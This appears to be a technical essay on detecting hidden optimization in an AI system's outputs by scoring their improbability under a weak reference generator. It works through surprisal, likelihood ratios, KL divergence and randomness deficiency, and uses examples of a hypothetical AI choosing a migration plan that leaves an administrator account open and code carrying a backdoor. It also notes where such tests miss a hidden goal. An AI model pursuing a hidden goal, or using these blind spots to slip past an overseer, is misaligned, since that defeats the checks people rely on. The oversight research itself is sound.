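# Measuring the optimization in an AI output by its improbability under a weak reference generator

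## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system that answers a request with a plan, a program or a text picks one of a great many outputs that would have satisfied the request. It may select among them for a goal that the user did not ask for and cannot detect from the output, which is called hidden optimization. One proposal in AI safety for limiting hidden optimization is to score an output by how improbable it would be under a much weaker reference generator, such as a random generator, a small language model or the body of human writing. The less probable the output, the more selection could have gone into it.

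The problem arises when the system is more capable than whoever checks its work. *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), an online essay, describes the situation with an "Oracle", a black box that takes an objective and returns an output that scores very well on it. Users can confirm the score, but they have no guarantee that the Oracle did not also choose the output for some other purpose. One reader worried that AI-written software could contain a backdoor that ordinary testing would miss because it depends on a particular valid way of writing the code, a subtle compiler bug and a hardware timing fault all occurring together. The author replied that such backdoors should be very rare among all the valid ways to write the program.

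That reply contains the intuition behind the approach. Some of the outputs that do the task would be dangerous because they also serve the Oracle's other purpose to a high degree. The essay assumes that this dangerous subset is far smaller than the full set, since highly optimized outputs have to be rare. If so, an overseer who could not recognize a dangerous output might still make one hard for the system to produce by limiting how selective the system can be. To do that, the overseer needs a numerical measure of selectivity, which comes from probability theory.

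### The probability of a whole text

A probability distribution over outputs gives each possible output a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. For a system that can return only four texts, the list 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 is a distribution. Real systems have far too many possible outputs to list, but a language model can compute the probability of any single one.

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and we look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. We can do the same at every position and multiply the results to get the probability of the whole sentence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the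 model gives "I" a probability of 1/16 as the opening word, "really" 1/64 after "I", "like" 1/8 after "I really", and "chocolate" 1/128 after "I really like". The product is 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million. This calculation uses the chain rule of probability, which is exact. When the text answers a request, the model is given the request first, so every probability is conditional on it.

Whole texts are improbable even when nothing about them is odd. Goodrich's lecture slides, *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, give two short exchanges that both open with "how are you this evening". The probability is 10^-9 for the exchange where the reply is a polite "fine, thanks" and a question in return, and 10^-15, a million times lower, for the one where the next line is a question about whether your house has ever been burgled.

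### Bits and surprisal

Numbers this small are easier to handle as logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3. The surprisal of an output is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. Each additional bit means that the probability is half as large. In the examples from *Parameter Golf* (2026), a write-up of a model-building contest, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 0.01 has about 6.6 bits, and a token that the model was certain of has 0 bits.

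Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The chocolate sentence has a surprisal of 4 + 6 + 3 + 7 = 20 bits. Goodrich's polite exchange comes to about 30 bits and the burglary exchange to about 50.

Surprisal can also be read as file size. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that the surprisal of a token is the smallest number of bits that can store it so that anyone with the same model can recover it. Greene measured this on several texts, including the 239-kilobyte first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV. Storing the encyclical took 0.713 bits per byte with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters, and 0.560 with the larger Qwen3-14B, or roughly 170,000 and 134,000 bits in total. Both models came out a year before the encyclical. A text's surprisal therefore depends on the model used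 to measure it, so any statement about bits has to name the model.

AI developers use the same quantity to grade models. They average it over the tokens of a large test text, usually with natural logarithms (one unit is about 1.44 bits), and call the result cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on behalf of OpenAI that companies compare their models by this figure and base shared safety standards on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve. These comparisons keep the text fixed and vary the model. To look for hidden optimization, one instead fixes the weak model and uses it to score another system's outputs, taking the total over each whole output rather than the average per token.

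### Comparing two sources

Two distributions matter from here on. P is the distribution of the reference generator, the weak source. Q is the distribution of the system under suspicion: how often it would return each output if the same request came again and again. The likelihood ratio of an output x is Q(x)/P(x), the number of times more likely the output is from the system than from the reference. Take a reference that returns each of four texts equally often, and a system with the uneven distribution from before:

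| Text | P | Q | Likelihood ratio Q/P | Base-2 logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1 |
| D | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1 |

The system returns text A twice as often as the reference does, and C and D half as often. Averaging the last column, with each text weighted by how often the system returns it, gives one number for the whole system: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × (−1) + 1/8 × (−1) = 1/4 bit. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the system sometimes returns an output that the reference never would, the ratio for that output is infinite, and so is the divergence.

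Surprisal can be calculated from the output and the reference alone. A likelihood ratio also requires the probability that the suspect system gave to that output, and KL divergence requires the system's behaviour across all its outputs. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, another online essay, proposes a method for cases where all this information is available. The method runs a potentially harmful model beside a known-harmless one and mixes their token probabilities so that the divergence from the harmless model stays under a limit.

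### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization

Counting optimization in bits goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who set out the idea in *Optimization* in September 2008 and returned to it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky wanted a way to express how much work a mind, or a mindless process such as natural selection, has done on the world. One example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms make a car of any kind, let alone one as good as a Corolla. Chess similarly has many legal moves and few winning ones. In both cases the process hits a small target in a large space, and the idea is to measure how small the target is.

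The calculation starts from a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best according to the process under study. The number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one, divided by the number of all possible outcomes, is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. The optimization power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a process achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance is one quarter and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst zero. *Optimization* notes that a process with 20 bits of optimization power hits a target that is one in a million.

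Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely in the absence of an optimizer, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, which stands for what one would expect if nobody acted. Optimization power is then minus the logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well. If the default process reaches either of the top two outcomes only once in 32 tries, the second-best outcome scores 5 bits instead of 2. Yudkowsky had described the quantity in similar terms, as how surprised you would be by the event if you believed that no optimization process was around. (One commenter objected at once that a likelihood ratio would be better evidence of an optimizer.)

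Yudkowsky extended the measure from states of the world to plans. Given the probable consequences of each plan and a numerical value for them, a plan can be measured by the fraction of all possible plans with an expected value at least as high. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and the definition serves as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

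The recipe in *Measuring Optimization Power* takes the preference ordering as given, which is a problem when goals are hidden. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string of heads and tails. If some mind wanted exactly that string, the result is a one-in-a-billion success and scores 30 bits, but if no mind wanted it, there is no success to score. To tell these cases apart, Yudkowsky required that a claim about what a mind wants make later observations easier to predict. An overseer with a single output from an untrusted system has few later observations with which to test such a claim.

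The other remark is that people judge a solution against a presumed base level of intelligence, not against random noise, and count only the improbability beyond that level. They give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even though a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find them. A small language model can serve as this baseline in a calculation. It already produces grammatical sentences and sensible first attempts, so these add few bits, and most of the count comes from whatever the small model would not have produced.

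### A reference generator and 1,024 plans

The reference generator takes the place of Yudkowsky's world without an optimizer. It should be weak for two reasons. First, the overseer can run a weak source as often as necessary, inspect its proposals and compute the probability it gives to any output. Second, the overseer can presume, with more confidence than for the capable system, that a weak source pursues no goals of its own. Improbability under the reference is the only warning sign, so if the reference already gave high probability to outputs that serve a hidden goal, those outputs would look ordinary. Every score depends on the choice of source, and which source best meets both conditions is a separate question.

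In a simple example, a hospital asks a capable AI system for a plan to move its patient records to new servers. The hospital's overseer also has a reference generator that, given the same request, proposes one of 1,024 plans, each equally likely. Every plan has a probability P(x) of 1/1,024 and a surprisal of 10 bits. Most of the plans fail because they lose records or take the wards offline for too long. The 64 plans that work form the set S. A single draw from the reference generator is in S with probability 64/1,024, or 1/16. If the hospital cares only whether a plan works, all 64 rank equally, and each has an optimization power of 4 bits.

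The capable system returns one plan, and the overseer confirms that it is in S. Two different systems could have produced it. One finds the 64 working plans and picks one at random. The other also finds all 64 but always returns plan 417, because it leaves an old administrator account open on the new servers and the system has a use for that account. The overseer has not noticed the account. If the first system happens to pick plan 417, the hospital receives the same document from either system, with the same 10 bits of surprisal.

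## Surprisal, rarity of the result and likelihood ratio

Plan 417 has the same surprisal and the same optimization power whichever of the two systems returns it. Only the likelihood ratio differs. The system that picks at random among the working plans returns plan 417 once in 64 requests on average, which is 16 times as often as the reference does, or 4 bits. The system that always returns plan 417 does so 1,024 times as often as the reference, or 10 bits.

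People loosely call all three scores improbability, which makes it easy to switch from one to another in the middle of an argument. But optimization power, the rarity of a result at least this good, depends on a preference ordering, and the likelihood ratio depends on Q, which an overseer usually has to guess.

### The same outputs under each score

Suppose we flip a coin thirty times. The reference is a fair coin, the preference is for more heads, and Q is a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 3/4. One possible sequence looks random and contains 15 heads, and another is all heads.

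The next example is a 200-token reply to an everyday question, with an average surprisal of 3 bits per token. The reference wrote it without any selection, so Q equals P. Suppose half of the reference's replies would have been at least as good.

The last case is a chess position. The reference is a model of a club player, and Q is a model of a grandmaster. The best move is a queen sacrifice, which the club player finds once in 1,024 tries and the grandmaster half the time. The worst move loses the queen for nothing in return. The club player also makes that move once in 1,024 tries, and the grandmaster about once in a million (2^-20).

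| Output | Surprisal | Optimization power | Base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty flips, random-looking, 15 heads | 30 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| Thirty heads | 30 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary 200-token reply | 600 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning queen sacrifice | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Careless loss of the queen | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The ordinary reply has the highest surprisal of any output in the table, and a reply twice as long would score 1,200 bits. Surprisal grows with every token that could have been different, whether or not anything steered the choice. It also gives the patterned coin sequence the same score as the patternless one, and the brilliant move the same score as the blunder.

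Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem, because selection can also make an output less surprising. Suppose the reference coin lands heads 90% of the time. A typical run of thirty flips has 27 heads and 3 tails, and a surprisal of about 14 bits. A system that forces every flip to heads produces a sequence with a surprisal of only 4.6 bits. An alarm that goes off at high surprisal would pass the rigged sequence and might stop the honest one. (Experiments on detection, which a later section covers, have run into the same trouble with raw likelihood.)

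Optimization power handles these cases better, but only because someone supplied the preference. If the goal had been to alternate heads and tails as often as possible, thirty heads would be the worst result and would score zero. An overseer who cannot see why the queen sacrifice wins may rank it as low as the blunder, in which case it no longer scores 10 bits.

Optimization power also does not measure difficulty. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, yet composing the song seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try random strings and could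 not see how the tester worked. It seems easy to us because we immediately think of a short program that solves it.

Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* were bothered that the score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who wrote an optimizer knows what result it will reach, so its success doesn't surprise them, and one commenter asked whether it then stops being an optimizer. Someone replied in the thread that the probability is always conditional on there being no optimizer, whatever the observer believes. A reference generator makes this probability concrete because it is a program that anyone can run.

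The likelihood ratio gives the ordinary reply zero, as it should, and separates the brilliant move from the blunder by 19 bits. The difficulty is choosing Q. Thirty heads scores 17.5 bits when Q is the weighted coin and would score the full 30 if Q were a coin with two heads, though neither coin has a goal. Yudkowsky noted that if a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. A high ratio shows that Q predicts the output better than the reference does, but showing that Q describes something with a purpose requires a further argument.

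### The objection from p-values

Yudkowsky wrote that optimization power "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", which means revising beliefs in light of evidence. On this view, a highly optimized event is strong evidence of an optimization process. The commenter who called for a likelihood ratio argued that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the chance, if some hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Optimization power is minus the logarithm of that chance, with "no optimizer" as the hypothesis. It does not account for how probable the same result would be if there were an optimizer.

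The commenter's example was a result with 10 bits of optimization power, in a world where we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A result this good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without an optimizer, but an optimizer should never produce a result with only 10 bits. The result is therefore evidence against an optimizer, even though it is rare without one.

If the outcomes in the example are sorted into one-bit bands, the 10-bit band holds results at least as good as a one-in-1,024 result but short of a one-in-2,048 result. The reference generator produces a result in this band with probability 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048. Suppose the optimizer falls short of 100 bits about once in a million tries (2^-20). Even if every miss fell in the 10-bit band, the likelihood ratio of optimizer to reference would be 2^-20 divided by 2^-11, or 1/512. A result in this band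 therefore moves even prior odds to at least 512 to 1 that no optimizer was involved.

The commenter accepted that the original reasoning works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. If it lands in each of 128 bands with probability 1/128, the ratio for the 10-bit band is 2,048/128 = 16, and the ratio doubles with every further bit. The evidence, measured in bits, then equals the optimization power minus a constant. But assuming equal probabilities is itself a way of modeling the optimizer, so the calculation still depends on a Q.

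Statisticians have made the same complaint about p-values in general. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) cites Richard Royall's view that the strength of evidence should not depend on the probabilities of values that were not observed. A tail probability does, because it includes the probability of every outcome better than the observed one.

I think the objection succeeds against using optimization power as evidence that an optimizer was present. It is much weaker when an overseer wants to limit how rare a result a system can reach, because rarity is then the quantity that matters.

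### How often the reference raises a false alarm

Suppose the overseer picks Q before seeing any output, and treats a likelihood ratio of 2^b or more as an alarm. An output from the reference then sets off the alarm with probability at most 2^-b, however badly Q was chosen.

To prove this, let A be the set of outputs that the reference can produce and whose ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at least 2^b. For each output in A, P(x) is at most 2^-b × Q(x). Summing over A shows that the reference's chance of producing an output in A is at most 2^-b times Q's chance. Q's chance is at most 1, so the reference's chance is at most 2^-b.

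Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, reach the same result through averages. If the outputs come from the reference, the likelihood ratio averages at most 1. Since the ratio is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches 2^b or more at most a fraction 2^-b of the time. In the earlier example with four texts, the ratio averages 1 under the reference and equals 2 a quarter of the time, within the limit of one half. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) calls this result the universal bound and traces it to work by Kerridge in 1963 and Robbins in 1970.

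It matters that Q is chosen before the output is seen. Someone who looks at thirty fair coin flips and then proposes a source that always returns that exact string gets a ratio of 2^30, whatever the string is. No Q can give a higher ratio for that output, since Q(x) cannot exceed 1. Surprisal is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the best Q chosen in hindsight.

Optimization power has a milder form of the same fault. If every outcome worse than the observed one is removed from the reference, the remaining source gives the observed outcome a higher probability than the reference does, by a factor of 1 divided by the reference's chance of doing at least as well. The logarithm of that factor is the optimization power. So optimization power is also a log-ratio, but for a source whose cutoff depends on the result. An overseer can avoid this by setting the cutoff beforehand. The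 hospital did so by defining the set S of working plans, so the 4 bits for a working plan are the logarithm of an ordinary likelihood ratio, and the proof applies to them.

Ramdas and Wang explain the difference with a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a contract whose payout depends on which output appears. Someone who trusts the reference will sell the contract if its average payout under the reference is at most a dollar. A payout equal to the likelihood ratio meets this condition. A payout of one over the p-value does not, because it lets the sceptic choose the best bet after seeing the result. Its average is infinite when optimization power has no upper limit, because each of the infinitely many one-bit bands adds at least half a dollar.

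By definition, the reference reaches b bits or more of optimization power with probability at most 2^-b. But 10 bits of optimization power are not equivalent to 10 bits of evidence. One conversion that Ramdas and Wang give, 1/√p − 1, turns a p-value of 1/1,024 into 31, or just under 5 bits. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values* (2024) discusses an upper bound due to Sellke and colleagues, which is about 54 to 1, or 5.8 bits, for the same p-value. That bound covers only certain classes of alternative, and bounds of this kind can be far too high. In one of the paper's coin-flipping examples, a similar bound was about a thousand times the actual likelihood ratio.

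An overseer seldom has a single Q in mind, but can list several and average them. The average is itself a source the overseer has chosen in advance, so the false-alarm limit still holds. With 1,024 equally weighted candidates, the log-likelihood ratio is at most 10 bits lower than if the overseer had guessed the right one. When the goal could be anything, the list becomes very long, and the next section covers that case.

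The inequality promises less than one might think:

- It limits how often outputs from the reference set off the alarm, but does not say that an alarm is probably right. If one output in 10,000 comes from Q and the rest come from the reference, an output with a ratio of 1,024 still has only about a 9% chance of having come from Q.
- It does not say how often a real optimizer would be caught. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, point out this asymmetry. Limiting false alarms requires only the reference. Limiting missed detections requires a definite distribution for the other side, and if Q describes the wrong optimizer there is no guarantee about the real one.
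- It assumes that innocent outputs really do follow P. If they come from some other harmless source, such as a person with an unusual writing style, the limit of 2^-b no longer applies.

### A goal-based model in place of Q

A Q can be built from a suspected goal, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do for simple decision problems in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The suspected goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to the worth of each outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each rate of success at getting the cheese, they take the most random behaviour with that rate, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal. They then pick the behaviour that best predicts what the mouse does and compare its predictions with those of uniform chance.

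MacDermott and colleagues interpret the average log-ratio between goal-directed and random behaviour as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is goal-directed. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per decision. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always avoids it, because both are equally predictable from the goal.

If the goal is unknown, they search a class of utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. They tried this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a target region without falling off a cliff. As the target grew from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell because the target became easier to reach. The score for the unknown goal stayed high because the best behaviour, heading for the nearest target squares, looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal of reaching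 only those squares.

Such a search is another choice made in hindsight, and it can explain anything if the class of goals is rich enough. The paper acknowledges that any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so applying the measure to a language model's own text would tell us little. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no such score is objective, because it shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. This seems true of a likelihood ratio, but it doesn't seem to make the ratio useless, because the overseer can still say which Q was used and when it was chosen.

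### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

Optimization power as Yudkowsky defined it uses only the order of the outcomes, so a second-best result counts the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, looks for a measure that takes the sizes of the differences into account. One attempt measured each outcome's utility from that of the worst outcome, but then the score changed if somebody added a terrible outcome that never happens. In August 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties they wanted in a measure and proved that very few measures could have them all.

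The measure takes the reference distribution P, the distribution Q that the system achieves, and a utility function. They had six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in any of the inputs cause only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing. (The unit and the zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.)
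4. The score is zero if Q has the same average utility as P.
5. A higher average utility always gets a higher score.
6. If a system behaves in one way some of the time and in another way the rest of the time, its score is the weighted average of the two scores.

A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure should be interesting and not weird.

The proof starts from the sixth requirement, that a system's score is the average of some score for single outcomes. The fifth requires that average to rank all distributions in the same order as average utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that two scales whose averages rank all distributions alike can differ only in their unit and zero point. The score for single outcomes is therefore the utility function on a different scale. The fourth requirement sets the zero at the reference's average utility. The system's score is then its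 expected utility minus the reference's, divided by some unit. The unit may depend on P and on the utilities in complicated ways, and that dependence might still yield an interesting measure, but the authors took the result as fairly strong evidence against one.

Yudkowsky's measure avoids this by violating the first, fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose there are three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, and the reference returns each equally often, so its average is 2.33. One system always gets the middle outcome. Another gets the best half the time and the worst half the time, so its average is 2, which is worse than the reference. Yet the second system's average optimization power is 0.79 bits, higher than the first system's 0.58.

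Whether that is a defect depends on what the measure is for. One reader asked why working a menial job should count as more optimization than getting away with armed robbery, merely because the job pays more. On that view, the score should reflect how hard something is to bring about, and the fourth and fifth requirements are the ones to drop.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the sixth requirement instead. His proposal starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how far a distribution departs from the reference regardless of any goal. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance among all distributions whose average utility is at least as high as the system's. A system that causes a large disturbance for a modest gain is therefore credited only with the disturbance that the gain required.

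The published version measures the disturbance by KL divergence, averaged over the reference rather than the new distribution. In the example with three outcomes, the steady system has an average utility of 3. The smallest disturbance that gives this average is 0.14 bits, and it changes the probabilities of the outcomes to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If a system does worse than the reference, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would raise it to the reference's average. The system that gambles between best and worst scores −0.02 bits. The scores now rank the two systems in the same order as their average utilities, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that the measure meets the first five requirements in general.

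It does not provide a score for single outcomes that averages to the system's score. An overseer who has one document and does not know Q cannot calculate such a score.

It also discards the information that an overseer worried about hidden optimization would want. In the hospital example, disturbance is measured by the KL divergence averaged over the system's own outputs, because the published version would be infinite for any system that never fails. The least disturbance that always produces a working plan is 4 bits, achieved by sampling at random from the reference's working plans. Both systems therefore score 4 bits, although the one that always returns plan 417 has an actual divergence of 10 bits.

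## How much selection could serve a goal nobody asked for

The system that always returns plan 417 diverges from the reference by 10 bits. Finding a plan that works takes only 4 of them, and selecting plan 417 from the 64 working plans accounts for the other 6. The hospital never asked for that second selection, so at most 6 bits could have served a hidden goal.

Let S be the set of outputs that do the task, and suppose they are ranked by how well they serve some further goal. The user did not ask for this goal and cannot tell from an output how well it serves the goal. Let H be the outputs in S above some cutoff in the ranking, and let p be the probability that an output of the reference is in H, once we discard those that fail the task. A system engages in hidden optimization when it returns outputs from H with probability greater than p, and does so because they serve the goal. If it always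 returns an output from H, and p is 2^-k, the system has made k bits of hidden selection.

Suppose that four of the 64 working plans, including plan 417, leave the old administrator account open. The restricted reference proposes one of these four plans 1 time in 16. A system that always picks one of them in order to keep the account open has therefore applied 4 bits of hidden selection.

### Task bits and leftover bits

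Assume that every output the system returns does the task. (An overseer can arrange this by rejecting the failures and letting Q describe whatever gets through.) Restricting the reference to S divides the probability of each working output by P(S), so that the probabilities again add up to one. The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is then 1/P(S) times the ratio of Q(x) to the restricted reference's probability for x. Taking logarithms and averaging over the system's outputs gives

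KL(Q from P) = −log₂ P(S) + KL(Q from P restricted to S).

The term −log₂ P(S) is the amount of selection the task requires, in bits, and every system that always succeeds needs it. The remaining term is the leftover bits. The table applies the formula to five systems the hospital might be dealing with.

| What the system does | Total bits | Task | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random among the 64 working plans | 4 | 4 | 0 |
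| Picks at random among the 8 shortest working plans | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Picks at random among the 4 that leave the account open | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Always returns the working plan that comes first in the alphabet | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Always returns plan 417, for the sake of the account | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Leftover bits put a ceiling on hidden selection. To see why, apply the formula again with the restricted reference in place of P and the set H in place of S. For a system that always lands in H, the leftover bits equal k plus another divergence, and a divergence is never negative. So k cannot exceed the leftover bits. A system with 3 leftover bits cannot always return a plan that leaves the account open, because that takes 4. (It could do so some of the time, which matters once the limit applies to an average.)

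But leftover bits do not prove hidden selection, because they show only that the system was selective, not why. The alphabetical system has as many leftover bits as the one whose goal is the account, and any program that gives the same answer every time has all 6. A preference for short plans uses 3 bits and may even be welcome.

Sampling from S at random, in proportion to the reference's own probabilities, brings the leftover bits to zero. The simplest way to do this is to draw from the reference until a plan passes the check, which takes 16 draws on average in the hospital's case. (A quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best fraction q of the reference's proposals, uses the same idea.) Sampling evenly from S can leave some bits over. For example, if one of the 64 working plans accounted for half of the reference's successes and the other 63 shared the rest equally, a system that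 picked evenly among all 64 would have about 0.9 leftover bits. A plan with zero leftover bits can still be unsafe, since one in 16 randomly sampled working plans leaves the account open, though nobody chose it for that reason.

The split also depends on how the user states the task. If the hospital adds that the wards may be offline for at most an hour, and only 16 of the 1,024 plans manage this, the task takes 6 bits of selection and a system that always returns the same plan has 4 bits left over. A more demanding request leaves less room for a hidden goal, but it also makes success rarer under the reference, so random sampling takes longer to find a plan that works.

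For a single document from an unknown Q, the overseer has to assume the worst case, that Q would always return that document. The leftover bits are then the surprisal minus the task bits. The ordinary 200-token reply has 600 bits of surprisal, and half of the reference's replies would satisfy the task, so the task takes 1 bit and 599 are left over. Almost any long text gets a similar figure, so the overseer needs some way to tell from the text itself whether any selection served a goal nobody asked for.

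### Goals invented after the fact

We can't directly measure the output's optimization power for the hidden goal because nobody knows what that goal is. Trying goals until one fits is another choice made in hindsight, and every output fits some goal. Devine (2009), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, repeats a familiar illustration of this mistake, in which an archer shoots at a blank wall and someone then paints a bull's eye around the arrow.

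*Measuring Optimization Power* argues that some of the evidence is needed to justify assuming there is a mind at all, some to infer what it wants, and some to infer how powerful it is. Only the remainder counts as net support for that explanation. To turn this into a calculation, we can subtract the length of each goal's description, in bits, from the evidence for that goal.

Suppose that, before seeing any output, we fix a language in which binary strings describe sets of outputs and no description is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin flips starts with a particular L-bit description with probability 2^-L. It can't start with two different descriptions, so these probabilities add up to at most one. We call an output suspicious if it falls in some described set whose probability under the reference is at most 2^-(L+c), where L is the length of the set's description. The reference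 then produces a suspicious output with probability at most the sum of 2^-(L+c) over all descriptions, which is at most 2^-c however many goals the language can describe.

The goal of producing exactly this random-looking string of 30 flips scores 30 bits but takes about 30 bits to describe, so subtracting the description length leaves about zero. "All heads" has the same description however long the run is, so its score soon exceeds its description length. Subtracting description length also improves on the equal weights of the previous section, which deducted the same 10 bits whichever of the 1,024 candidate goals was scored, because simple goals now have less deducted than elaborate ones.

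### Randomness deficiency

Letting the descriptions be computer programs takes this idea as far as it can go. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, define the randomness deficiency of an output x as its surprisal minus its Kolmogorov complexity, where the program may use the distribution P as an input:

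d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P).

An output has a high deficiency if a program can specify it in far fewer bits than its improbability under the reference, measured in bits. All sequences of fair coin flips of a given length are equally improbable, but most have no description much shorter than themselves, so their deficiency is close to zero. In Devine's example of 200 heads in a row, a program needs a little more than 8 bits to state the number 200 and run a loop, so the deficiency is about 192 bits. A sequence with 180 heads and 20 tails takes about 94 bits to describe, so its deficiency is about 106 bits.

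The deficiency has the same probability bound as a likelihood ratio, because 2^-K(x|P) can serve as Q. It weights each output by its simplicity, and the weights add up to at most one, provided that no program is the beginning of another. By the argument in the previous section, the reference therefore has a probability of at most 2^-c of producing an output with a deficiency above c bits. Without the condition on programs, outputs with a high deficiency can together have a large probability, as pointed out in a letter to Andrei Kolmogorov printed in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009).

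Vereshchagin and Shen also prove that this choice of Q is the best of its kind. Any other score that a program can approximate from below and that gives the same guarantee against false alarms can exceed the deficiency by at most a constant.

The deficiency avoids two problems with raw surprisal. The first is that surprisal grows with length. A typical 600-bit reply from the reference has no description much shorter than 600 bits, so its deficiency is near zero, and it stays near zero if the reply is twice as long. The second problem arose with the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, where a thousand heads in a row have a surprisal of only 152 bits, against about 469 for a typical run. A short program can print a thousand heads, and even if that program takes 20 bits, the deficiency is above 130.

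To look for a hidden goal, the overseer should measure the deficiency relative to S, since success at the task could produce a high deficiency relative to P. When the outputs in S are equally likely, *Algorithmic Chaos* gives the deficiency relative to S as log₂|S| − K(x|S), where |S| is the number of outputs in S. It adds that if this deficiency is small, x has every simple property that nearly all members of S share. An output with a low deficiency therefore differs from the other working outputs only in ways that take many bits to describe.

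Suppose a request for a program has 2^5,000 acceptable answers, all equally likely under the reference. One in 2^400 of them contains a certain kind of backdoor, which can be described in 150 bits. We can specify one of these programs by describing the backdoor and then giving the program's position in the list of the 2^4,600 programs that have it. That takes 4,750 bits instead of 5,000, so the program has a deficiency of at least about 250 bits. A program chosen at random from the acceptable answers would have a deficiency this large with probability at most 2^-250. If one acceptable program in 2^100 had the backdoor instead, describing the backdoor would take 150 bits and save only 100, so the deficiency could be zero. If the goal involves a secret random key, the description must also include every bit of the key.

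So this test misses a goal if its description is at least as long as the selection made for it. For example, plan 417's deficiency relative to the 64 working plans cannot be much above 6 bits, and no ordinary language can express "leave the old administrator account open" in so few bits.

Another limit of the test is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program for an output proves that its deficiency is high, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is low, because someone may find a shorter program later. An overseer can therefore justify an alarm but can never declare an output free of patterns. In practice, the overseer would use the output's compressed size under some fixed compressor instead. The bound on false alarms still holds if no compressed file is the beginning of another, but the overseer would notice only the patterns that this compressor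 exploits.

The other limit is the choice of language. The complexities that two programming languages assign to the same output can differ by at most a constant, because a translator between the languages has a fixed length, but that constant can be large. One language could have a one-bit instruction for plan 417, and another could need a page every time it mentions the plan. This hardly matters for outputs with thousands of bits of deficiency, but it can determine the result for the 6 bits in the hospital's case. Choosing the language in advance keeps the false-alarm bound valid, but the language may still be a poor choice. Vereshchagin and Shen call the field more theoretical than practical because of both limits.

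### Functional information in biology

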